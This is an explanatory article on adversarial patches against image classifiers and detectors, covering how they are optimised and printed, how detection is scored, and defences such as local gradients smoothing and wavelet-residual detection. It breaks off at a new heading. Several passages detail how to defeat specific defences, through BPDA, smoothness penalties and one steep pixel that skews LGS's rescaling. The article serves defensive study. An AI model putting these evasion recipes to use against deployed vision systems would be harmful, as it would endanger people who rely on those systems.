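# Detecting adversarial patches from image gradients, saliency and high-frequency content

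## What an adversarial patch is and what can give it away

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a vision model get the image wrong. It may be a sticker on a table, a print on a T-shirt or a square of pixels pasted into a file, and people can usually see it. In the older kind of adversarial example, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. But a visible patch can often still work. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) points out that many models run without anyone checking each input, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) records dozens of patches and related physical attacks that researchers have since built against image classifiers, traffic-sign readers, and detectors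 of people and vehicles.

Because the attacker changes only one region of the picture, that region has to outweigh everything else in it. Its pixels therefore tend to look unusual, or its influence on the model is unusually large, and a program can search for either.

### The patched image

The usual formula for an attacked image appears in Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, and later papers on both attack and defence repeat it:

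x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, an array of numbers (width × height × colour channels) scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The mask m is an array of the same shape that is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere. The array δ (delta) holds the patch's pixel values. It is as large as the image, but only the entries under the mask matter. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and x′ is the image that reaches the model. For example, if the image has the value 0.40 at some position and δ has 0.95, the formula gives 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 if the position is under the mask and 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.40 if it is outside it.

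The patch replaces the part of the image underneath it. A conventional attack adds a small δ to the whole image and keeps every entry of δ below a fixed bound. A patch is limited in area rather than in how much each pixel can change, so any pixel under the mask may go from black to white.

The attacker still has to clip δ so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1, because a real image cannot contain values outside that range. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) criticises DPatch, an early attack on object detectors, because its patches were never inside the allowed range and so corresponded to no actual image. Karmon and colleagues ran their attack with and without clipping, and compared the unclipped version to shining a bright torch into someone's eye. It matters which version a patch detector was tested on, since an unclipped patch is easier to spot and no camera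 could produce it.

To find δ, the attacker needs the model gradient, which is the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to the input pixels. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) describe a typical loop in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. The attacker fills δ with random values, then pastes the patch, runs the model and computes the loss. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each patch pixel would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a fixed step in that direction, clips the values to the range 0 to 1, and repeats the process from the pasting step. In their version, the attacker can also move the patch a few pixels at a time towards wherever the loss is highest.

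### Kinds of patch

An attacker makes a universal patch once and uses it on many images. An image-specific patch fits a single image, often at a single position. Image-specific patches are stronger for a given size, which is why Rao and colleagues train their models against them. However, the attacker has to know the image in advance, and someone who puts a sticker in front of a camera usually does not.

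Patches also differ in purpose. A targeted patch is meant to make the model give one chosen answer, such as "toaster", while an untargeted patch only has to make it give a wrong one.

Both of these make a classifier assign a wrong label. A hiding patch makes an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a scene and scores each box, miss something. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes a patch that hides people by minimising the highest "objectness" score in the image. An objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) applies the same idea to aircraft seen from above, and leaves class scores out of the loss because lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for something else. A successful hiding patch leaves a missing box and no wrong label,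 so a defence that starts by tracing a label back to the part of the image that produced it won't work.

### The two standard attacks

Defenders first tried most of their detectors on two attacks, Brown's printable patch and LaVAN.

Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that anyone could print and put anywhere in view. The obstacle was that an adversarial image optimised for one exact view often stops working when the camera moves. They borrowed the remedy, Expectation over Transformation, from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. At every optimisation step the attacker draws random transformations (a rotation, a change of scale, a shift), applies them, computes the model gradient through them, and averages. The result works reasonably well across the whole range of transformations and perfectly for none. Brown and colleagues added random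 images and random positions to the average. With A(p, x, l, t) standing for "apply transformation t to patch p and paste it into image x at location l", the patch they look for is

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Because the average runs over images, the patch comes out universal.

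"Adversarial Patch" describes patches trained against five classifiers at once to make them answer "toaster". Each patch size was tested on 400 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a demonstration with a printed patch, a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table scored 97% for "banana", but with the patch lying next to them it scored 99% for "toaster". A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch. Patches disguised by keeping them close to a tie-dye pattern during training retained much of their effectiveness.

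By Karmon and colleagues' reading, Brown's patch has to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the conditions tested, and a disguised one has to cover about 35%.

LaVAN ("localized and visible adversarial noise") uses much smaller patches that are not designed to be printed. Karmon and colleagues placed a 42 × 42 pixel square, just under 2% of the area of a 299 × 299 image, near a corner to avoid covering the main object. They optimized the patch to both raise the target class's score and lower that of the current top class. With image-specific, unclipped patches, the model predicted the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of trials, and no longer predicted the original class in 98%. Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel was enough to restore the correct prediction with high confidence.

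Karmon and colleagues then made universal patches for 14 target classes and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images. When clipped to legal pixel values, the patches made the target the top answer in 74.1% of attempts, but with 90% confidence in only 28.3%. Without clipping, the figures were 89% and 43%. "LaVAN" in a results table can therefore refer to quite different attacks, since the patch may be universal or image-specific and brittle, and either clipped or unclipped.

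### Three jobs called detection

In this literature, "detection" covers at least three tasks: deciding whether an image contains a patch, locating the patch by estimating the mask m, and neutralising the patch so that the model gives the right answer despite the attack.

A system can do any of these three jobs without the others. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) alters suspicious regions in every incoming image and never raises an alarm; the paper places its method in a "transformation" stage, separate from detection. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) does all three in turn. Success at one job does not guarantee success at the next. A defence may find the patch exactly and black it out, and the model may still answer wrongly because the patch covered something needed for the right answer. A false alarm wastes an operator's time or stops a machine, while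 a misfiring neutralising step damages a clean image without alerting anyone. The choice between raising an alarm and neutralising the patch depends on what the surrounding system can do with an alarm. A guard can respond by looking at the camera feed, whereas a car at speed still needs the model to classify what is in front of it.

### How the papers keep score

Two main numbers describe a detector's alarms. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. How often an alarm is real also depends on how rare attacks are. Papers differ on whether the detection rate includes attacks that failed to fool the model. Suppose a tester patches 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the model, and the detector flags 760 of those 800 and 40 of the other 200. The detection rate is 95% (760 out of 800)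 if only successful attacks count, and 80% (800 out of 1,000) if all attacks count. Both methods are valid, so comparing detection rates across papers requires checking which attacks each paper counted.

Neutralising defences are usually measured by clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the shares of unattacked and attacked images that the model classifies correctly with the defence in place. Some papers report the attack success rate instead, which for targeted attacks is not the complement of robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle that they had textured so that a classifier would label it a rifle. The classifier labelled 82 of them "rifle" and only 2 "turtle". It gave the other 16 some other wrong label, so the targeted attack failed on them even though the classifier was wrong.

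Robust accuracy also depends on how hard the attacker tries, so a figure reported without a description of the attack means very little. Rao and colleagues trained a model on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 set with patches placed at random. Its clean accuracy was about 91%. Against patches of the same kind, its robust accuracy was 83.6% when the attack ran for 10 iterations, 81.9% at 100 and 42.8% at 1,000.

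### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and optimises the patch to fool both the detector and the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified and limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can know and do. In the simplest case, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and minimises the total.

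A gradient-based attack needs the defence's derivative, and many defences do not have a useful one. Thresholds, rounding and cut-outs change in jumps, so a slight change to a pixel usually leaves their output the same. Their derivative is therefore zero or undefined, and an optimiser that follows gradients stalls. Defenders have often mistaken this stall for security. Attackers get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

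The defended model is f(g(x)), where g is the non-differentiable cleaning step and f is the classifier. In the forward pass, BPDA runs the defence exactly as deployed and computes the loss from f(g(x)). In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of g with that of a smooth function that resembles g. If cleaning barely changes most images, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can use the identity function, whose derivative is 1. In practice, the attacker evaluates the derivative of f at g(x) and applies it to x as if g were not there. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend to cancel out. The smooth function should be used only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

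Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to an attacker, and BPDA and related methods broke six of those completely and one partly. One defence, which replaced each pixel with a coarse stack of ones and zeros, kept 50% accuracy against its designers' own attack but 0% under BPDA. These defences were built against faint perturbations of the whole image, so the figures do not carry over to patches, though the method does. However, a defence that erases a suspicious region changes the image most at the pixels the attacker controls, where its output g(x) looks nothing like x. The identity is then a poor approximation of g, and a failed BPDA attack may only mean that the attacker should have picked a better one.

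A defence may still be breakable even if its designers have tried adaptive attacks on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

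### Why patches come out noisy, and what a camera does to them

The formulas above don't tie a patch pixel to its neighbours. The optimiser changes each pixel according to its own derivative, in whatever direction helps the attack, even if that puts white next to black. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, reports that perturbations optimised for effect alone come out abrupt and noisy in many experiments, whereas natural images are mostly smooth. Naseer and colleagues make the same observation about Brown's patch and LaVAN, and base their defence on it. Besides noise, Karmon and colleagues' universal patches contain fur, eyes and rough outlines of the target class, something like a miniature of it.

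Printing and photographing a patch degrades fine noise. A printer cannot reproduce every colour or every sharp transition. Distance removes more detail. If a patch designed to be 300 pixels wide spans only 30 pixels in the photograph, each camera pixel averages roughly a 10 × 10 block of the design, and detail smaller than the block disappears. Defocus and motion blur similarly average neighbouring points. *DAP* (2023), which presents a patch for evading person detectors, warns that cameras may fail to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels. *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) cites earlier findings that abrupt variations cause larger printing and camera errors than smooth patterns do.

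Attackers who print therefore add a smoothness penalty to the loss, most often the total variation

TV(p) = Σ √( (p(i+1, j) − p(i, j))² + (p(i, j+1) − p(i, j))² )

in which p(i, j) is the patch pixel at row i and column j and the sum runs over the whole patch. Similar neighbours make it small. Many of them also add a non-printability score, the distance from each patch colour to the nearest colour the printer can produce. Both terms were still standard in 2025, when *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) used them.

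According to the face-recognition paper, the smoothness penalty slows the optimisation and lowers the success rate in digital tests, but raises it for printed examples. So an attacker who only pastes patches into files has reason to leave them noisy, while one who prints them has reason to smooth them even when there is no detector to evade. Digital patches are therefore easier for a detector of fine detail to catch, and testing it only on them leaves out the harder cases.

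Random transformations do not enforce smoothness by themselves. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues varied the scale (from 0.9 to 1.4), rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way), brightness and position, and added noise, but did not explicitly apply blur. Brown and colleagues did not optimise for printability, and suggest this is one reason their printed patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled much of the frame.

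### The candidate traces

Detection methods have used five properties to identify adversarial patches. Three describe pixels, and a program can compute them without running the model under attack.

The image gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Its size at a point is the square root of the squared horizontal change plus the squared vertical change, which is exactly the term inside the total variation sum. In other words, attackers who smooth their patches for the printer are already minimising what a gradient detector measures. (The image gradient has nothing to do with the model gradient, in spite of the name.)

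High-frequency content is the part of an image that varies over a few pixels, such as edges, fine texture and noise. To isolate it, a program represents the image as a sum of waves of different lengths, the shortest being two pixels long, and keeps only the short ones. High-frequency content overlaps heavily with the image gradient, because a sharp change between neighbouring pixels produces a large gradient and requires short waves to represent. Frequency analysis can also distinguish a single sharp edge from a repeating texture.

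Local entropy measures how varied the pixel values are inside a small window. It is H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, in bits, where pₖ is the proportion of pixels in the window with value k. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits. A window of n pixels reaches the maximum, log₂ n, when every pixel has a different value.

The other two traces describe what the patch does to the model. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of an image influences a given output. Chen and colleagues start from the basic version, which takes the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel. Brown and colleagues believed that their patch works by being far more salient to the network than real objects are. If so, the patch should stand out on such a map.

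Karmon and colleagues tested that idea and found little support for it. They took 2,800 patched images and gradually adjusted the pixels of each until the classifier dropped the false label or returned to the true one. Then they found the 42 × 42 window with the largest adjustments. Depending on the variant, that window overlapped the patch in 0.13% to 5.4% of cases. A randomly placed window would overlap it in about 2.65%, so two of the eight variants did about twice as well as chance and the other six did worse. The experiment does not rule out saliency as a trace, because it used one classifier and very small patches, and it added up several gradient steps where an ordinary saliency map uses one derivative. But it clearly shows that the patch can't be assumed to be the brightest spot on the map.

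The remaining clue is the patch's ability to change the prediction on other images. A transplant test cuts out the suspicious region, pastes it onto hold-out images (clean pictures the defender keeps for the purpose) and checks whether their predicted class changes too. A universal patch should change it, because its maker optimised it to work across images. An image-specific patch may not. Karmon and colleagues' image-specific patches failed on a new picture unless a border of the original image was copied with them, so a transplant test could well miss a patch that had fooled the model.

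### An 8 × 8 example

The pixel traces can conflict, because an image can have high entropy even when neighbouring pixels differ only slightly. For example, an 8 × 8 image with grey levels on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) could contain the levels 0 to 63 in reading order. Each level occurs once, so each proportion is 1/64 and the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the maximum for 64 pixels. But the grey level changes gradually, by 1 from each pixel to the one on its right and by 8 to the one below.

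A black-and-white checkerboard filling the same square has only two pixel values, each in half the pixels, so its entropy is 1 bit. Adjacent pixels always differ by 255, the largest difference possible. A detector that flags high entropy would flag the ramp and miss the checkerboard, and a detector that flags steep gradients would do the opposite.

The reason is that entropy ignores arrangement. Shuffle the ramp's pixels, or gather the checkerboard's black squares on the left and its white ones on the right, and the entropy stays where it was while the neighbour differences change completely:

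| 8 × 8 image | Entropy | Difference to the right | Difference below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, levels 0 to 63 in reading order | 6 bits | 1 | 8 |
| The same 64 levels, shuffled | 6 bits | about 22 on average | about 22 on average |
| Checkerboard | 1 bit | 255 | 255 |
| Left half black, right half white | 1 bit | 0, except 255 at the boundary | 0 |

If the camera moves back until each of its pixels covers a 2 × 2 block, the checkerboard becomes a uniform grey with no gradient and no entropy. The ramp becomes a 4 × 4 image with 16 different levels and 4 bits of entropy, which is again the most its size allows. Its neighbouring pixels now differ by 2 in one direction and 16 in the other.

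## Smoothing regions with steep image gradients

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), a defence by Naseer and colleagues, uses the image gradient to find blocks of the picture in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. It darkens the pixels with steep gradients inside those blocks, then passes the altered picture to the classifier. It requires no training and no knowledge of the classifier. If the checkerboard and the ramp from the example above were pasted into a photograph, LGS would turn the checkerboard almost entirely black and leave the ramp nearly unchanged.

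### How LGS darkens a patch

LGS first computes the size of the image gradient, written ‖∇x‖, at every pixel. It then rescales these sizes to run from 0 to 1 across the image:

g = (‖∇x‖ − smallest ‖∇x‖) / (largest ‖∇x‖ − smallest ‖∇x‖)

A pixel with g = 1 therefore has the steepest gradient in its image, though that gradient may be small in absolute terms.

Darkening every pixel in proportion to g would also darken the outlines of ordinary objects, and Naseer and colleagues report that this lowers accuracy on clean images. To limit the damage, LGS divides the map of g into blocks of 15 × 15 pixels that overlap by 5 and averages g inside each one. If the average exceeds 0.1, the block keeps its values. Otherwise LGS sets g to 0 throughout the block, except at pixels shared with a block that keeps its values.

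LGS compares a block's average gradient with a threshold, so it usually leaves a single outline alone. Suppose a 225-pixel block is flat except for one straight vertical edge, as steep as anything in the image. Fifteen pixels have g = 1 and the rest have g = 0, so the average is 0.067, which is below the threshold. A thin vertical line has an edge on each side, which doubles the average to 0.133, and LGS selects the block for smoothing. A noisy patch has steep changes nearly everywhere, so its average is far above the threshold.

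The last step darkens the image:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

The defender chooses the strength λ (lambda), and the program clips λg to between 0 and 1. At λ = 2.3, a pixel with the value 200 and g = 0.3 keeps 1 − 2.3 × 0.3 = 0.31 of its brightness and falls to 62. Once g reaches 0.435, λg reaches 1 and the pixel falls to 0. At λ = 1.5, the first pixel would fall only to 110, and g would have to reach 0.667 before it went black. LGS therefore darkens pixels with steep gradients rather than blurring them, despite its name, and the noise in the patch disappears because little brightness is left to vary.

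LGS locates and suppresses suspicious regions without raising an alarm, so Naseer and colleagues give no detection rate or false positive rate. A developer could count the kept blocks and raise an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold, but clean images also have such blocks, so the threshold would need its own testing.

### Results on ImageNet

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on Inception v3, an image classifier, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They made LaVAN patches 42, 52 and 60 pixels wide, which cover about 2%, 3% and 4% of the image, and put each one at a random place along the border. The attack ran for up to 1,000 steps per image and stopped early if the classifier gave a wrong answer with 99% confidence. In this first test, the attacker optimised the patches against the classifier without LGS.

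The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier labelled correctly, together with results for two older image-processing methods.

| Defence | No patch | 42 px | 52 px | 60 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| LGS, λ = 1.9 | 71.84 | 70.40 | 68.84 | 66.98 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
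| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35 | 18.14 | 6.23 | 2.06 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25 | 53.10 | 48.73 | 43.59 |

At λ = 2.3, the patches have little effect on accuracy, and even the largest lowers it by less than two percentage points compared with clean images put through the same defence. But the defence itself lowers accuracy on unattacked images from 75.61% to 71.05%, a net loss of 2,280 correct answers in 50,000.

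Raising λ from 1.5 to 2.3 loses 1.67 points on clean images and gains 13.7 points against the largest patch, but only 3.2 points against the smallest. A defender who expects attacks to be very rare might prefer the lower setting, since the loss applies to every clean image and the gain only to attacked ones. Naseer and colleagues do not report values above 2.3, so their figures do not show when raising λ further stops being worthwhile.

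The border positions favour the defence because a black square near the edge of a photograph rarely hides the object to be classified, whereas one in the middle might.

Brown's patch is larger, at 95 × 95 pixels or about 10% of the image, and would have covered the main object in many pictures. Naseer and colleagues therefore prepared only 1,000 images, all of which the undefended classifier labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence. With LGS, the classifier labelled 90.5% of them correctly. These images must have been easier than average, because its accuracy on clean validation images was only 71%. The result shows that LGS can remove the effect of a large universal patch, but 90.5% should not be taken as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

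### JPEG compression and median filtering

Researchers had already proposed JPEG compression and median filtering against faint whole-image perturbations, and both remain tempting because they take almost no effort to add. Both process the whole image uniformly, without trying to locate a patch.

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, stores the colour at lower resolution, and describes each 8 × 8 block as a sum of waves. It then divides the strength of each wave by a constant and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the constant is 50, a wave of strength 20 becomes 0.4 and rounds to 0, while a wave of strength 400 becomes 8 and returns to 400 on decoding. Lower quality settings use larger constants. This probably explains much of the table, because rounding removes faint noise, but a patch's waves can be arbitrarily strong. At quality 80, JPEG raised accuracy against the smallest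 patch only from 11% to 18%, and even at quality 10, where clean accuracy had dropped to 60%, it did much worse than LGS.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the window around it, here 3 × 3 pixels. It removes isolated specks well, and in these tests it came second to LGS among the methods in the table. But it can leave regular patterns unchanged. In a black-and-white checkerboard, the window around a white pixel contains five white pixels and four black, so the median is white and the filter changes nothing.

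The median filter and JPEG compression also fell far behind LGS on Brown's patch. For a fair comparison, Naseer and colleagues chose settings that gave roughly equal accuracy on clean images. Under attack, accuracy was 49.1% with the median filter, 45% with JPEG at quality 30, and 90.5% with LGS.

JPEG compression looks better in a recent test on robots. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch attack on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. On two of the four sets of tasks tested, the patch still succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts at JPEG quality 75 and above. At a quality of about 50 to 60 and below, its success rate fell to between 0% and 12% on three of the four. When the researchers included JPEG compression in the attacker's optimisation loop, the success rate at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%, so compression still helped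 somewhat against an adaptive attacker, at least in this setting. On ImageNet, the classifier was right only 37% of the time at quality 40 under the smallest LaVAN patch, so a JPEG setting that is safe for one model can't be assumed safe for another.

### An adaptive test that LGS passed

Naseer and colleagues also tried an attack that took their defence into account. They ran BPDA on 1,000 images with 42-pixel patches, using the same target class, position and number of steps for every defence. The attack succeeded on 88% of images with no defence and 18% with LGS at λ = 2.3. The median filter and JPEG gave little protection, with attack success rates of 75% and 73.3%.

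They had expected LGS to resist BPDA. A patch attacker can change only the pixels under the mask, rather than the whole image, and LGS pushes the noise there close to zero, which they thought left BPDA very little room to search.

But LGS restricts only differences between neighbouring pixels. A 42 × 42 colour patch has 5,292 adjustable values, and each can still take any level as long as the values next to it are similar, so the attacker can still use any smooth patch. The low success rate could therefore mean either that no smooth patch is effective or that the search failed to find one that is.

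There is good reason to suspect the search. BPDA in this form treats the defence as the identity function in the backward pass, which amounts to assuming that a pixel raised by 1 comes out 1 higher. Suppose the image gradients in a picture range from 0 to 200 grey levels, and a patch pixel has the value 200, with 140 to its right and 200 below it. The difference of 60 gives g = 0.3, and LGS outputs 62, as before. Now raise the pixel to 201. The difference grows to 61, g rises to 0.305, and the output falls to about 60. Ignoring the clipping, the derivative of the smoothing step is

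dT/dx = (1 − λg) − λx · dg/dx

which here equals 0.31 − 2.3 × 200 × (1/200) = −1.99. The identity gives +1. For this pixel the attacker's estimate is wrong in both size and sign, and each step based on it makes the patch darker when the attacker wanted it brighter.

Where g exceeds 0.435, LGS clips the pixel to black, so a slight change to the pixel has no effect on the output and the true derivative is zero. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, found that this clipping caused most of the missing derivatives when they attacked LGS. The near-zero values that Naseer and colleagues cited as a reason for resistance can therefore stall a gradient-based attack even if a working patch exists.

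### The re-attack by Chiang and colleagues

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked LGS again, along with digital watermarking, an earlier defence that finds the patch with a saliency map and masks it. They used Inception v3 for LGS, as Naseer and colleagues had, and placed the patches only in the corners of ImageNet images. They first ran an ordinary iterative attack on the undefended classifier to check that they could reproduce the published results, and they mostly could. Then they gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

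| Defence | What the attack includes | 42 px | 52 px | 60 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Classifier only | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | Classifier and LGS | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | Classifier only | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Classifier and watermarking | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The 14%, 5% and 3% measured with LGS are close to the 11%, 2.79% and 0.78% that Naseer and colleagues measured with no defence. The comparison is rough because the image samples differ, but it suggests that LGS had lost nearly all of its protective effect.

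For digital watermarking, BPDA with the identity function was enough. For LGS, Chiang and colleagues differentiated the smoothing step, which multiplies the image by 1 − λg. They could not differentiate the choice of blocks, which switches abruptly at the threshold, but found that the smoothing step alone supplied enough information. From its derivative, an attacker can tell that two neighbouring pixels are suppressed less when the difference between them is smaller, which the identity function does not capture.

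The two tests also define success differently. Naseer and colleagues required the classifier to give one particular wrong answer, while Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve. An 18% success rate in the first test therefore does not mean 82% accuracy. Nobody tested both kinds of derivative under the same definition, so the published figures can't show how much of the gap each difference explains. Within the second test, only the attacker's treatment of LGS changed, so the fall from 78% to 14% is the better guide to how well LGS works against an attacker who knows about it.

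Chiang and colleagues then tested much smaller images, letting the attacker place the patch anywhere and averaging the results over three models. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure 32 × 32 pixels, a 5 × 5 patch reduced the undefended models to 0.4% accuracy. LGS raised accuracy to 22% when the attacker ignored it, but only to 0.5% when the attacker included it in the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a 2 × 2 patch left the undefended models with 80.1% accuracy. With LGS, the models scored 90% when the attacker ignored the defence but 60.7% when the attacker included it, which was worse than having no defence.

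The same researchers say that LGS depends heavily on its settings even against simple attacks, and that Naseer and colleagues give no procedure for choosing them. The researchers tuned the settings by trial and error, which worked for some combinations of image and patch size but not others, and they left out the cases where LGS performed too badly for a useful comparison. Anyone who installs LGS on a new camera will probably have to tune the block size, threshold and λ again.

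### Natural texture and the relative scale

LGS darkens any region with steep gradients, even when there is no attack. Foliage, gravel, railings and printed text can all have many edges within a 15-pixel block. In the CIFAR-10 test with 5 × 5 patches, LGS lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 51.2% with the settings Chiang and colleagues chose. Chen and colleagues, whose own method, Jujutsu, outperformed LGS in their later tests, also criticize LGS for corrupting features that the classifier needs.

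The damage matters more when a model has to make a prediction for every pixel. Scheurer and colleagues tested LGS on optical flow, the task of estimating how each point moves between two video frames, using driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. LGS made all seven flow models they tested less accurate on unattacked frames. For GMA, one of the more accurate models, the average error rose from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels. However, their settings were harsher than the original ones. They tuned λ to 15, at which a pixel in a kept block turns black once g reaches 0.067, so their figures probably overstate the harm LGS would do at λ = 2.3.

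A second weakness is that LGS rescales gradients to 0–1, so one very steep edge anywhere in the frame changes g everywhere else. Suppose the image gradients in a photograph range from 0 to 200, and the average in one block of the patch is 25. The block's average g is 0.125, which is above the threshold, so LGS smooths the block. Adding a black pixel with white pixels to its right and below it creates an image gradient of 255 × √2, or about 361, which becomes the new maximum. The block's average g drops to 0.069, below the threshold, and LGS leaves the block alone although nothing in it has changed. The attacker can put that pixel inside the patch, or the scene may already contain a similar edge. Dividing by a fixed number would prevent this, but the number would have to suit both bright sunlight and fog.

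Scheurer and colleagues produced this sort of effect with a hand-drawn checkerboard patch, designed to make the image gradients as large as possible. The patch had little effect on the flow models themselves. Outside the patch, it changed the output of RAFT, another accurate model, by an average of 0.19 pixels without LGS and 1.45 pixels with it. In a frame without a patch, LGS darkened road and cars all over the scene. When a patch with very steep gradients was added, the darkening was concentrated on the patch instead, as expected from the rescaling. In one example with an optimised noisy patch, the estimated motion of a car became *more* accurate under attack. A steep pattern can thus change a system's behaviour through the defence alone, and a test that compares the attacked output only with the defended clean output will show a large disturbance even where the attack has undone some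 of the damage caused by the defence.

### Patches that stay below the threshold

The easiest way to evade LGS is to make a patch without steep changes. The ramp from the earlier example changes by 1 to the right and 8 downwards, so its image gradient is about 8. In a photograph whose largest image gradient is 200, the ramp has g = 0.04, and no block inside it would reach the threshold, however large the ramp was.

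Scheurer and colleagues attacked LGS by adding the patch's own image gradients to the loss, which penalised steep changes. The penalty also gave the optimiser a direction to follow where clipping had removed the derivative. On FlowNetC, the one flow model that LGS clearly helped, an ordinary patch caused an average change of 73.74 pixels without the defence and 3.75 with it. With the defence in place, a patch optimised against LGS caused an average change of 23.36 pixels. Many of the resulting patches were smooth, but those for the most accurate models were noisy, apparently because disturbing LGS now worked better than evading it.

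LGS can still work against patches made with a smoothness penalty, the total variation term, which people already add to patches they print. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on hiding patches made for 11 detectors, with a total variation term as part of the general recipe for the patches. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the people and draws fewer wrong boxes. LGS raised the average score from 30.74 to 71.58, the fourth-best result and within five points of the best (76.53), although its worst single result was 29.55. LGS also coped with several patches at once, since it examines every block. On the detector YOLOv3, average precision fell from 78.37 with one patch to 72.63 with three.

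In a separate test, the researchers printed patches and photographed them with a phone, and LGS removed these effectively too. The smoothness needed for printing is evidently not enough to keep a patch below the threshold in most cases, so an attacker has to optimise for more. Zheng and colleagues did this by including patch smoothness in the loss. They found LGS easier to bypass than defences that target high entropy or excessive activity inside the network, because a patch can be effective without sharp differences between its pixels.

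## Finding patches by their high-frequency content

LGS compares each pixel only with its immediate neighbours. Frequency methods sort the changes in an image by width, so a program can examine one-pixel specks separately from eight-pixel blocks. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, isolate the fine detail and train a small neural network to recognise patches in it. Their detector flags an attack without altering the image.

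### The residual detector

The detector makes a denoised copy of the image x and subtracts it:

R(x) = x − g(x; σ)

Here g is the denoising program and σ is its estimate of how noisy the image is. A larger σ makes the denoised copy smoother, so more of the image ends up in the residual R(x).

Arvinte and colleagues denoise images with wavelets. A wavelet transform splits an image into local averages and local differences. In the simplest version, the Haar wavelet, the program stores the average of two neighbouring pixels and half their difference. For the values 100 and 104, it stores 102 and 2. It then repeats the process on the averages, which gives differences between wider and wider areas. To denoise the image, it moves the differences towards zero and rebuilds the picture. This removes faint noise, which consists of small differences, but keeps most outlines.

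Suppose the program moves every half-difference 5 closer to zero, stopping at zero. The pair 100 and 104 becomes 102 and 102, which leaves −2 and 2 in the residual. The pair 20 and 220 becomes 25 and 215, which leaves −5 and 5. No residual value can exceed 5 in magnitude, however much the two pixels differ. A noisy patch still stands out because nearly all of its pixels have residuals of that size, while those of a smooth wall are close to zero.

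Arvinte and colleagues use a more elaborate rule, adaptive Bayesian shrinkage. They averaged the residuals of 200 test images. In clean images, the residual was largest near the centre, where objects tend to have edges. In attacked images, the patch produced a larger residual than those edges, even when it was in the centre.

The network that classifies the residual has only three hidden layers. Its training set contained clean images, clean images with random noise of up to 3 grey levels, and images with successful patch attacks. These attacks were weak, changing each pixel under the patch by at most 8 or 16 grey levels out of 255.

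### A rule for very small patches

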